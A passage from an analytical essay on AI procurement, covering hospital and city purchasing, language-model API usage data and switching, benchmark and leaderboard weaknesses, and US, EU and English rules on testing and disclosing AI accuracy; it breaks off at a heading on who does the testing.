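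The managers could consult data scientists and had senior radiologists who could label images, but they became less certain about accuracy than when they had only the published scores. A hospital may therefore give accuracy less weight after a careful evaluation, because it has learned how little it can conclude from the figures.

### The English panels and their bidders

The panels that bought chest-imaging AI for the English health service had to judge bids mainly from documents. Each network received four to nine bids. Panel members told Ramsay and colleagues that bidders had done little to tailor their proposals to local IT systems, and that a demonstration on those systems might have helped them decide. A demonstration would have shown them a good deal about integration, but they would have needed a test on many past scans to learn much about accuracy.

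Some trusts already worked with an AI supplier, and their clinicians preferred a supplier they knew. Panel members scored the bids independently before agreeing on a winner, which helped to prevent one trust's preference from deciding the outcome for the whole network. Independent scoring can therefore limit an existing supplier's advantage, though the researchers do not say how often a familiar supplier lost.

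Every network also faced queries from losing bidders, some of whom alleged bias or brought legal challenges. A panel that expects a challenge has good reason to prefer criteria it can easily document. Without comparable test results, it may feel safer relying on certificates and completed forms than on a radiologist's impression that one product reads scans better. This is an inference from the disputes, since the researchers did not report panels changing their scores for this reason.

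The programme required trusts to collect data on their services before and after they installed the software, but many struggled to do so. In the Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), one evaluator said that a site's ability to monitor the software's impact had seemingly not affected whether it received funding. In the later results, some trusts followed up more patients after installing the software and others followed up fewer. Overall costs fell slightly, but the gain in patients' health was negligible.

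One trust stopped using its tool because the supplier went bankrupt. This makes the clinicians' preference for a supplier they knew look more sensible, since a hospital can lose a tool when its supplier fails, however accurate the tool is.

Ramsay and colleagues warn that the participating sites may have been more enthusiastic than the rest, and they interviewed few procurement staff. Their account is therefore stronger on what clinicians and project leaders found difficult than on how purchasing departments weighed the bids.

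### What makes people consult a tool

Buying a tool does not oblige anyone to use it. In *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu and Talwalkar (2025) interviewed 16 people about why professionals choose to consult AI. Six worked in medicine, four in journalism, four in public health and welfare, and two in law. Five of the 16 were mainly researchers who had worked closely with such professionals.

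Many interviewees cared about errors, especially false statements by language models. But they seldom had a measured accuracy to go on, and one doctor said that many clinicians struggle to judge whether a model is good. Being able to catch a mistake seemed to matter more. A public health worker was happy to ask AI for a spreadsheet formula because a wrong formula doesn't work. She would be less able to spot a wrong prediction about a disease outbreak, even if the model got predictions wrong less often than formulas.

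Ease of checking may partly explain why the interviewees described AI as common for searching through documents in journalism, law and public health, but rare for reviewing patients' histories. A journalist can open the document the software found and read it. A doctor can check a summary against the record, but finding out what the summary omitted may require reading the whole record, which removes most of the time saved. Doctors also mentioned confidence in their own expertise, doubts about the models' safety and fear of liability.

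Workload itself mattered. In professions with high burnout, even a little extra work can put people off a tool. Suppose software saves a doctor five minutes on one patient in ten but takes one minute to open for every patient. Over ten patients she spends ten minutes to save five, so she will sensibly stop using it, however accurate it is.

These interviews are weak evidence of differences between professions. Only two of the 11 people approached in law agreed to take part, and people with strong opinions about AI were probably more willing to talk. The interviews are more useful for identifying reasons that a survey about accuracy would miss. *In Artificial Intelligence (AI) We (Dis)Trust?*, a case study of a European airline, likewise found that whether the airline automated a decision or kept people involved depended on both the fit between tool and task and what staff trusted or distrusted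 the AI to do.

### When a tool gives cover and when it adds exposure

Interviewees repeatedly raised liability when discussing the use of AI. "All the clinicians have malpractice insurance. Do the algorithms?" asked a medical researcher, who would not want "to be told what to do" by software unless somebody else took on the liability. Another interviewee listed the possible defendants: the company that made the model, the programmer, the health system that bought it and the doctor. A legal expert said judges might avoid relying on AI because a bad decision could hurt them if they later ran for office.

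One reason for this fear is that human mistakes are often easier to explain. A welfare researcher told Yu and Talwalkar that there is usually a way to justify a person's mistake, such as saying that somebody failed to check properly. A manager who has to explain why an opaque score was wrong may only be able to say that the software produced it.

A tool's correct warnings can also count against a radiologist who dismissed them, as with computer-aided detection on mammograms. Suppose a radiologist working alone would miss 10 cancers a year. Her hospital buys software that flags 8 of them, and she accepts 5 of the flags. She now misses only 5, but for 3 of them there is a record that she dismissed a correct warning. A less accurate tool that flagged just the 5 cancers whose flags she accepted would help the same number of patients and leave no such record, so she might prefer it if she is thinking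 about lawsuits.

The hospital, by contrast, can point out that it supplied the software and told staff how to use it. In England, radiologists must finish their own reading first, which guards against blindly following the software. But their interpretation also takes precedence over the AI's, so the final responsibility is theirs. Some senior clinicians asked who would be accountable if a condition went undetected, and the training did not resolve this. Once the software was in use, staff generally liked it and described it as a reassuring second pair of eyes. Reassurance is also a kind of protection from blame, although it may come from confidence in the diagnosis rather than concern about lawsuits.

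Contracts can move some of the financial risk to the vendor. City purchasing staff negotiated over whether a vendor would pay if residents sued the city for bias, and some AI vendors have offered to compensate law firms for losses from chatbot errors. These terms protect the organisation's budget better than they protect the person who made the decision. A lawyer remains responsible to the client for mistakes even if the vendor covers the losses, and may still lose their reputation or licence.

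A buyer who cannot interpret accuracy figures might still learn something from a vendor's promise to pay for errors, though even a generous indemnity is only weak evidence that a tool is accurate. The promise costs little if the vendor expects few mistakes, but also if the people harmed seldom find out that software was involved.

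## Sales and usage data from markets where buyers can compare

A developer choosing a language model can rely less on a vendor's promises, because she can try the model on her own work for a few dollars. Many firms build such models into their software through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, and pay by the token, a unit of text roughly as long as a short word. If buyers choose by performance anywhere, they should do so here, and their usage records are the best evidence against the claim that accuracy hardly matters to adoption.

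These buyers also have more to compare. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026), the number of developers that offer the best performance available at one or more price levels rose from two to eight in three years.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses records from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one API and publishes how many tokens each model handles. Azure's records show which models each business customer uses. Programming accounts for nearly half of OpenRouter's recent tokens and role-play for about 15%, so much of this use has nothing to do with decision aids. The records are more useful for learning how buyers behave when they can easily compare models.

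### How quickly users move to a new model

The ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60% of its tokens. The same ten had handled about 30% in September, and none of them existed in February. Over the year, the largest share passed from Anthropic to Google and then to xAI.

These figures overstate how much users switched, because the market was growing fast. Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, reports that weekly use of the leading models tripled between August 2025 and February 2026, from 3.2 trillion tokens to 9.9 trillion. A model with 30% of that use in August could have kept every customer and still had under 10% in February. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring how long a model's use stays above half its own peak.

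Successive models from the same company provide better evidence of switching. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost as much as use of the new model rose. Much the same happened when Claude 4 Sonnet came out at the same price as its predecessor. Since the supplier and the price didn't change, better performance is the obvious explanation, although some users may have wanted the latest model just because it was new or accepted a new default in their coding app. Hospitals moved much more slowly from Epic's first sepsis model to its second.

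New models took fewer users from rival companies. The release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had little visible effect on the use of OpenAI's GPT-4o or Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Demirer and colleagues think that some releases, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, mainly expanded the market. But in a growing market, a model can lose customers to a rival even if its total usage doesn't fall. When Gemini 2.5 Pro arrived, usage of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one of DeepSeek's models stopped growing, perhaps because some people who would have used them chose Gemini. The researchers looked only at the 20 days before and after each release, so they could easily have missed slower switching between companies.

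Customers often try several models but mostly settle on one. The share of Azure customers using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025, yet most of these customers did over 90% of their work with a single model. Demirer and colleagues infer that firms were experimenting, which fits buyers who compare products and then choose. These data show little about loyalty to suppliers, because the only widely used models on Azure at the time were OpenAI's. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that popular apps on OpenRouter used models from several companies, but each user of an app may still stick to one model.

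Some users do stay with a model for a long time. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) found that about 40% of users who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still active five months later, a far higher share than among later adopters. The researchers, who work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, believe that these early users had found a model that solved a problem no earlier model could. If so, they stayed because the model performed better. But they may also have built software around it and been reluctant to rebuild that software.

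### Test scores, prices and market share

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. Demirer and colleagues used an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from eight benchmarks. During 2025, the score of the model that processed the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44. This rise doesn't necessarily reflect strong demand for accuracy, because by then the median newly released model also scored a little over 0.4. Developers choosing at random among new models would have had nearly the same median score.

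Differences between tasks are better evidence, because all users choose from the same models. In late 2025 the average score was 0.51 for programming, 0.47 for science, 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. Developers seem to choose stronger models for tasks that weaker ones would fail, and to save money elsewhere. But they do not seem to base their spending on how serious a mistake would be. They paid $0.16 per million prompt tokens for legal questions and $1.40 for search-engine optimisation.

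The use of open models is harder to reconcile with the idea that buyers follow scores. Makers of open models publish the parameters, so any company with suitable computers can run them, whereas only the maker and its partners can offer a closed model. Open models cost about 87% less than closed models with the same index score. But in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models handled 80% of OpenRouter's tokens on average, at about six times the price. Users often chose a closed model even when an open one was both cheaper and higher-scoring. Nagle and Yue estimate that switching in those cases would have saved buyers $24.8 billion market-wide in 2025.

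That figure is an extrapolation from a platform with just under 1% of the market. It also assumes that a buyer loses nothing by switching to a model with a higher score, though that model may be slower, less reliable or worse at the buyer's task. Nagle and Yue suggest switching costs, trust in a brand and dislike of foreign models as possible explanations, but their data cannot distinguish these from differences in accuracy that benchmarks miss.

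The preference for closed models may also have been temporary. By June 2026, according to the investor Tunguz, open models handled 69.1% of the tokens on OpenRouter that could be classified as open or closed. But if closed models still cost six times as much as open ones, they would have received about 73% of the spending, even with a minority of the tokens.

Buyers seem to care much more about price when they know they are getting the same model. Aubakirova and colleagues compared different models and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. When Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same open model, the same price difference was associated with about 11% more use. The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because better models tend to cost more, which hides some of the effect of price in the first comparison. OpenRouter's software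 also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically, which makes buyers look more sensitive to price in the second.

Lisk's estimates also suggest that buyers do not see open and closed models as interchangeable. When a model's price rises, the percentage gain in use is about 15 times as large for rivals of the same type as for rivals of the other type. The exact ratio depends on the assumed size of the market, and a different assumption raises it to about 52.

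### Public rankings

Developers can consult several public rankings, which measure different things. Artificial Analysis ranks models by test scores. OpenRouter ranks them by tokens used. LM Arena asks people to compare two answers and vote for the better one, then turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. By the standard chess formula, the chance that a model rated R₁ beats one rated R₂ is

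1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁) ÷ 400))

A 20-point lead means winning only about 53% of votes, so a model can rank several places above another while being barely better. People also vote for the answer they prefer, and someone who asks a medical question may not know which answer is correct.

Companies can improve their rank without improving their models. Benchmark questions can leak into a model's training data, a problem that *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) lists among the main weaknesses of current benchmarks. A company can also test many versions privately and publish only the best result. If it tests ten equally good versions and each rating has a typical error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average.

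Giving a model away raises its place in a usage ranking. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 won a large share of OpenRouter's tokens within a week of its launch in August 2025, partly because it was free in the popular coding app Roo Code. A usage ranking could in principle start an information cascade, but the cascade should be less stable than one among hospitals, because a developer who doubts the ranking can cheaply test the models herself.

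It is hard to tell whether a rise in rank causes higher sales or only coincides with them. A model usually reaches the top of a ranking just after its release, when it is also getting press coverage and appearing in coding apps, so its use would rise even if nobody read the rankings. Lisk's analysis accounts for LM Arena ratings but gives each model a single rating from the end of the period, so it cannot show what happens when a rating changes. A better test would use cases where a model's rank changed but the model did not, for instance because the ranking's publisher corrected an error.

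A higher benchmark score does not guarantee more use. In April 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 72.9% of the tasks in a coding benchmark and cost $1.25 per million tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 60.4% and cost $3, yet Fradkin found that developers used Claude more. This comparison somewhat understates the link between scores and use, because the Claude score was for the model without its extra reasoning steps, and Google had at first limited how much developers could use Gemini. Claude may also have worked better inside coding apps. If so, developers were choosing based on performance in their own work rather than on the benchmark.

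### Why performance may count for more here

Suppose a developer has 200 past tasks with known answers, and each requires a model to read 10,000 tokens and write 2,000. At $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, testing a model on all of them costs $12. If one model solves 60% of such tasks and another 73%, a test of this size will usually reveal the difference. A single hospital usually has too few cancer cases to compare two image readers so easily.

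The two markets differ in other ways too, and a system for checking benefit claims is often further still from the developer's position:

| | Language model through an API | Hospital risk score | Benefits system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying it out | Costs a few dollars | Takes months of silent running | May require a signed contract |
| Noticing errors | The code fails or the user spots a bad answer | A missed case looks like any other illness | A claimant has to appeal or sue |
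| Switching | Can take minutes | Requires new data links, alarm thresholds and training | Requires a new contract and new links to official records |
| Who chooses | Often the developer who will use it | Managers or a committee, on behalf of doctors and nurses | Officials, while claimants bear the errors |

These conditions tend to occur together, so usage records cannot show which matters most. Being able to notice errors probably matters most, since a cheap trial is of little use to a buyer who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. A welfare office could test a language model on 200 past claims for $12, but the result would be only as reliable as officials' decisions on those claims.

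A firm that has built a product around one model also finds it harder to switch than the table suggests. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, a summary of a research workshop, notes that users often stay with older models even though OpenRouter makes it easy to switch. Testing a replacement takes work, and an application may depend on how one particular model behaves. A bank that wants a customer-service chatbot may first have to adapt a model to its private data and arrange the computing power to run it. Replacing that model may then be almost as much trouble as replacing a hospital's sepsis tool.

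### When the employer chooses

Many employees use the same language models without having chosen them, because an assistant comes with their office software or their employer buys everyone a licence. Demirer and colleagues' records do not cover such licences, but the value model predicts that performance should count for less in these cases. Suppose a firm with 2,000 office staff already has an assistant in its software, and a better one costs $20 per person a month. An employee who prefers the better assistant may be unable to switch alone, and switching everyone would cost the firm $480,000 a year. As with bundled tools in hospitals, the better assistant's advantage must be worth at least that much to justify the switch.

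Azure provides a partial test, because its customers could choose only among models that Microsoft hosted. When OpenAI released GPT-4o, a better model, in May 2024, the share of Azure customers using the older popular models fell steeply. GPT-4o was also cheaper than GPT-4, so performance was probably not the only reason customers switched.

Some employers go further and order their staff to use AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. The researchers themselves studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling completed code changes per engineer within a year, with the help of AI.

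Existing research gave little reason to expect a doubling. In the trials that He and colleagues cite, developers finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI, while one study of experienced developers found that AI made them 19% slower. The order still led many developers to adopt AI. Output barely changed when the order came, but rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI. By April 2026, developers were producing 44 code changes a month on average, up from 21 before the order. The technology officer's bet succeeded by the company's own measure, but the evidence of a doubling came ten months after the order.

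Even under the order, developers kept some choice. Of the 564 who were active for at least three months, 113 never adopted either of the two main tools. Most of the others came to use Claude Code, which the company introduced around the time of the order, and in February 2026 the company dropped the older tool, Cursor. Developers may have preferred Claude Code because it worked better, but the study doesn't explain the change, and managers may have encouraged it. Developers didn't have to consider price, since the company paid for unlimited use. Its spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

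The company also expanded its use of an AI reviewer that comments on code changes before the company accepts them. Unlike most tools that write code, the reviewer is a decision aid. The number of changes had tripled, while the number of people reviewing them had grown by only half. The share of changes that got an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, and the share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The company more likely made this shift because it was short of human reviewers than because it had evidence that the AI reviewer was accurate, since researchers have only begun to evaluate such tools.

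Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But they can reverse only the mistakes they notice, and people were reading less of the code. Heavy use of AI may therefore make errors harder to notice even in programming, where buyers have so far been unusually able to judge performance for themselves.

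## What the evidence means for procurement rules

A rule about accuracy can change a purchase only if the buyer learns something useful before committing to it. Current rules vary considerably in how well they ensure this, and one of the few that covered hospitals' prediction tools is about to end.

| Rule | Status | Where accuracy should affect a decision |
|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Issued in April 2025 | Before a federal agency starts using a high-impact tool |
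| US memorandum M-25-22 | Covers federal tenders and renewals since the end of September 2025 | When the agency tests bids, and again during the contract |
| US model cards for tools in health records | Repealed, with effect from 28 December 2026 | When a hospital or clinician reads the card |
| EU AI Act | Law since 2024, but the European Commission has proposed delaying the main duties | Before the supplier sells the tool |
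| English health-service buying guidance | Advice | When a buyer checks the supplier's claims |
| GovAI Coalition documents | Voluntary templates | When a city reads a vendor's answers or audits the tool |

### Federal agencies

Two memoranda from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) govern how US federal agencies use and buy AI. M-25-21 covers use, and its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is the main basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, a person's benefits, job or safety. An agency must test such a tool before using it. It must also pause any high-impact use that doesn't meet the minimum requirements, as the National Law Review explains, and publish any waivers with its reasons.

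These tests usually come after the agency has chosen a supplier. A bad result could delay or stop the launch, but the official who signed the contract may find a waiver easier to defend than a tool nobody uses. Many decision aids may also fall outside the strict rules, since an agency can argue that the decision rests mainly on an official's judgement rather than the score. In Michigan's fraud system, 44% of findings were wrong even when an official was involved, so an official's involvement may protect people less than it seems to.

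OMB's M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers purchases and moves testing earlier, when it is more useful. Agencies must test the tools that bidders offer "to the greatest extent practicable" before choosing one, and the contract must let them keep testing. For independent tests, an agency must use data that it has defined itself and that resemble its real cases, and it should keep those data from the vendor. Such a rule would have helped city employees who could properly test a product only after signing the contract.

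The wording gives agencies a lot of discretion, however. An agency can decide that testing five bids isn't practicable, or let the vendor run later tests under close supervision. Agencies without staff who can design a test will probably do both. The memorandum also exempts common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that suggests text, as long as they have substantial other uses. This saves agencies from testing every spelling checker, but buyers often choose bundled tools with the least deliberation.

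Another gap is that M-25-22 covers older contracts only when an agency uses an option to extend them. If an agency signed a five-year contract for case-management software in August 2025 and the supplier added a fraud score in 2027, M-25-22 would not apply until 2030 unless the agency extended or replaced the contract sooner. M-25-21 might still require the agency to test the score before using it, but the contract might not entitle the agency to the vendor's help. Even for newer contracts, agencies only have to consider asking vendors to announce new AI features.

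### The end of model cards

Since January 2025, suppliers of federally certified health records have had to give users 31 pieces of information about each prediction tool they provide, including its training data, how they validated it and how well it performed. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) abolished these "model cards" in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a rule it released in October. According to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026), the rule also ends suppliers' duty to manage the tools' risks.

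Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that ONC removed only 14 of its 60 certification criteria, after proposing to remove 34. It still removed the model card requirements, although a large majority of public comments opposed doing so.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives both sides of the argument. ONC held that clinicians rarely opened the cards while caring for patients and that compliance discouraged investment. Some commenters replied that the real readers were the hospital teams that buy tools and check their safety. If so, the number of clinicians who open a card is a poor measure of its value. For example, if only a five-person committee at a hospital with 2,000 clinicians reads a card and then rejects a poor tool, the card has changed what all the clinicians use, even though only about 0.25% of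 its possible readers opened it.

But there is no good evidence that committees used the cards this way. The original rule required plain-language descriptions that users could reach "via direct display, drill down, or link out", according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). This format suits someone looking at a score on a screen better than someone comparing rival products. The rule also set no common test, and suppliers' disclosures were often incomplete. A committee might have learned from a card that nobody outside the company had validated a sepsis model, but it could not easily have used the cards to rank two models.

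Clinicians may have wanted different information anyway. Mingels and Penders (2026, *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts stressed technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to act on a tool's output. With so few interviews, the finding is only suggestive, but it would explain how a card could be useful to a buyer even if clinicians on the ward didn't read it.

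The repeal probably matters most to small hospitals, which may have to accept their records supplier's standard terms. A large hospital can demand the same information in its contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and test the tool itself.

### Europe, England and American cities

The EU AI Act places most of its obligations on suppliers. High-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring, welfare and medicine, must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and suppliers must state that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Organisations that use these systems must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee them and monitor how they work. The Act does not require these organisations to compare products or test one locally before buying it. Accuracy therefore mainly affects which tools can be sold, and buyers can choose among those tools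 on other grounds.

These duties were scheduled to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Whichever dates apply, tools already on the market by then are largely exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. As with the American memoranda, a tool an organisation already has gets less scrutiny than a new one.

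In England, the health service advises buyers directly. *A Buyer's Guide to AI in Health and Care*, which its digital unit published in 2020, tells them to ask whether a product performs as its maker claims and whether it will work in practice. These are good questions, but buyers need data to answer them, and the chest X-ray panels had no data comparing the products.

American cities have a similar difficulty with vendors' answers. The GovAI Coalition, a group of local governments, publishes an AI FactSheet for vendors to fill in, with questions about training data, test conditions and performance. It also publishes a Vendor Agreement, with contract terms that require the vendor to correct any AI incidents and give the government a way to monitor and audit the tool. Most of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied planned to adopt only the items they considered most important.

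The FactSheet helps employees who don't know what to ask, and even a blank answer to the performance question is informative. But honest answers may not be enough for the city to choose between vendors, for instance if one reports 92% accuracy on easy cases and the other 85% on hard ones. The Vendor Agreement is more promising because it lets the city check performance itself, provided it has the staff and data to do so. Neither document helps when an employee buys a tool on a purchasing card, and cities that join another government's contract often don't renegotiate its terms.

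A city can also acquire AI as part of another service. In Planning Magazine's *The Powerful Tool Behind Your AI Buying Decisions*, Emily Royall, who co-chairs the coalition's procurement committee, imagines a public works department that hires a planning firm, which then hires a company that uses AI to grade every street. If the grades favour wealthy neighbourhoods, neither the department nor the planning firm may be able to explain why. Because the city has no contract with the grading company, it could not enforce the Vendor Agreement against that company.

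### Purchases that price or politics decided

In August and September 2025, four companies offered their AI assistants to US federal agencies for $1 or less per agency, for periods of roughly a year to eighteen months. OpenAI and Anthropic each asked for $1, Google for 47 cents and xAI for 42 cents.

At these prices, any test costs more than the product. If ten employees each spend two hours comparing assistants, and their time costs $60 an hour, the agency spends $1,200 to choose between products that cost about a dollar. But a poor choice would cost far more. If 5,000 employees each lose ten minutes a week to the weaker assistant's mistakes, the agency loses $2.3 million worth of staff time over 46 working weeks. A rule that bases scrutiny on price would therefore lead agencies to examine these purchases far too little.

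The low prices also made it unusually easy to compare assistants fairly, since an agency could give different ones to different teams and see which did better. The more important choice comes when the low prices end. By then employees are used to one assistant and may have built their work around it, so its supplier can charge more without losing the agency as a customer. OMB tells agencies to protect themselves with clear pricing and the right to move their data elsewhere, but an agency has to insist on these terms while the product is nearly free, when bargaining may not seem worth the trouble.

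Politics can override test results. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Defense Department use them for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to be able to use them for any lawful purpose. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the order in March. The dispute was about who sets the limits on the models' use, not their accuracy. Under the order, even an agency that had found Anthropic's models the best for its work would have had to replace them.

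This is only weak evidence that the government did not care about accuracy, because a buyer can reasonably turn down a supplier whose conditions it dislikes, however good the product. But it does mean that testing rules have limited force when officials far above the testing office make the decision.

### How the remedies would work

With a minimum standard, buyers can avoid a comparison they may be unable to make. Royall suggests that cities set a performance threshold for each use of AI before they sign a contract, as they do for road conditions. Choosing the right measure is difficult. Epic's second sepsis model would have met a minimum AUROC of 0.80 at all four health systems where Wong and colleagues tested it, yet most of its alarms there were false. A limit on false alarms would be closer to what nurses care about, but the same tool might then pass at one hospital and fail at another.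 Suppliers would also gain nothing from exceeding the standard unless buyers rewarded them for it.

A paid local trial accounts for differences between hospitals. The buyer runs two finalists silently on its own cases and pays both vendors so that a small company can afford to take part. The trial takes longer when the tools are closer in accuracy. Suppose each tool raises ten alarms a day. If 13% of one tool's alarms are correct and 26% of the other's, the hospital needs about 140 alarms from each, or two weeks of data, for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. If the figures are 13% and 15%, it needs about 4,700 from each, or more than fifteen months of data.

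Local trials can expose a bad tool but don't reliably distinguish between two similar ones, though a wrong choice between similar tools does less damage. A hospital has to run the trial before it awards the contract, and it has to count the cases each tool missed, because a tool can look precise simply by raising few alarms.

Showing scores side by side takes little work once comparable results exist. The experiments with Italian officials suggest that a table of scores probably weakens outside pressure, though the evidence is thin. The table should include the organisation's current tool and the cost of replacing it. Otherwise the panel may pick a better tool that the organisation never installs.

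Tying payment to results gives the vendor a reason to use what it knows about its own product. New York's gunshot-detection contract set no penalty for false alerts. Suppose a city instead pays $100 for each confirmed shooting and deducts $10 for each false alert. If p is the chance that a bang is gunfire, the vendor gains from sending an alert when

100p > 10(1 − p)

so it should send one whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. The city can choose the deduction to match how many false alerts it would accept in order to catch one more shooting, which is ten in this example.

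Tying a vendor's pay to results works only if both sides can verify them. If a gunshot detector correctly reports a shooting that leaves no casing or witness, the alert would count against the vendor. Payment can also reward the wrong thing, and OMB warns agencies to check that their measures match their goals. In WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states, AI companies help decide whether to approve treatments in advance and earn part of their pay from savings on denials. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas and that the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so the clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The companies had little financial reason to make the AI approve more, but these figures don't prove that the payment distorted its decisions, because the AI may have been right to leave doubtful cases to people.

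At renewal, the buyer can review the tool using its own records, which it lacked at purchase. OMB asks agencies to evaluate a tool's value periodically and, where practicable, to set criteria for ending its use. Setting these criteria before launch would help, because people who have worked with a tool for three years can probably find a reason to accept almost any result. But a review requirement does not counter inertia if the tool stays in use by default whenever no one reviews it.

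An expiry date reverses that default, since the tool switches off unless somebody makes a case for keeping it. But good tools can then be lost because nobody reviewed them in time. Suppose an organisation has 80 tools worth keeping and 20 that are not, and it fails to review a tenth of each group on time. It keeps two bad tools if unreviewed tools stay on, and loses eight good ones if they switch off. In this case, the expiry date is better only if keeping a bad tool does more than four times as much harm as losing a good one.

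That may well be true of software that accuses people of fraud, but probably not of software that sorts email. Staff who miss a good tool can also ask for it back, whereas the people a bad tool harms may not know it exists. A hospital would need to be more careful with an expiry date than an office would, because switching off an alarm that nurses rely on could be dangerous.

### Small buyers, empty compliance and the case for freedom

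Most of these remedies are easier for large organisations. If a trial costs $60,000 in vendors' fees and staff time, a hospital that spends $50,000 a year on the tool can hardly justify it. Twenty similar hospitals could share the trial for $3,000 each, although the result would be less reliable for any hospital whose patients differed from the rest. Royall argues that no single city has enough market power to set standards alone and that cities should pool their purchasing. Federal agencies already have a basis for sharing. OMB has told the government's central purchasing agency to build a repository of contract clauses, negotiated prices and other resources, and it forbids contracts that stop agencies from disclosing test results internally. Agencies should next add those results to the repository.

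An organisation can also obey a rule without letting it affect its decisions. A committee can file a FactSheet that nobody reads, or test a tool it has already decided to buy. Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts this kind of compliance when an organisation mainly wants to look responsible. One inexpensive safeguard is to require the buyer to write down, before a test, what result would lead it to choose something else. A determined buyer could still set a standard it knows its preferred tool will meet, but there would be a record of that standard.

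Some buyers would do better without any of these rules. A developer who can try several language models on her own work does not need a rule requiring her to compare them. A hospital whose patients wait weeks for a CT scan may gain more from another scanner than from a better image reader, and a compulsory trial would take money from the scanner. Rules also burden suppliers. Pennic reports that the government expects its October rule to save $108.1 million a year, though this covers all the changes, not just the model cards. Small suppliers find such costs hardest to bear, so heavy requirements could strengthen the large record suppliers, whose bundled tools already have an advantage.

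The case for letting buyers choose freely is much weaker when someone else suffers from the errors. A bank pays for the card fraud that its software misses, but an agency that wrongly bills people may gain from the mistake until a court intervenes. Procurement rules could reasonably require an independent local test and an expiry date for the agency's software, however cheap it is, and let the bank make its own choice.

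## What the evidence means for third-party evaluations and safety cases

A rule that makes an agency consider independent test results is of little use unless somebody produces them. A third-party evaluation is a test of an AI system by a body that neither makes nor buys it. Before such a test can lead a buyer to a better tool, the tester has to measure accuracy and publish the result. The buyer has to see it before signing the contract, be able to compare it with results for the other options, and then act on it. Each of these steps has failed in practice:

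| Step | A case where it failed |
|---|---|
| Measured | Ten of the 14 chest X-ray products that NICE assessed had no relevant evidence |
| Published | Outsiders published very little about Epic's first sepsis model for about three years |
| Seen before the contract | Chicago signed for gunshot detection in 2018, and its inspector general reported on the alerts in 2021 |
| Comparable | Vendors bidding to US cities tested their products on their own private data |
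| Acted on | US cities dropped two new messages that had improved results by more than 20 percentage points |

An evaluation may change few purchases even if the evaluator has tested every tool on the market, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose the evaluator has a 50% chance of publishing a given result, a buyer has a 50% chance of seeing a published result in time, and a buyer who sees it has a 50% chance of being able to compare it with others. Buyers who can make the comparison change their choice 30% of the time. The evaluation then changes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.0375 of purchases, or about 4%. A more precise test would barely raise that figure, but doubling any one of the four probabilities would double it.

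Each chance in this calculation applies only to the cases that passed the step before, so it would be a mistake to estimate each step separately for all buyers and multiply the results. Suppose half of all hospitals have a data team that finds results in time and can compare them, and the other half do neither. Then 50% of hospitals pass both steps, not the 25% that multiplying the separate rates would give, and the evaluation changes 7.5% of purchases. All of those purchases are by hospitals with data teams, which probably needed the help least.

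An evaluation may be worthwhile even if it improves only about 4% of choices. If 1,000 hospitals buy a tool and each improved choice is worth $100,000, the evaluation produces about $3.8 million in benefits, which would pay for a lot of testing.

### Who does the testing

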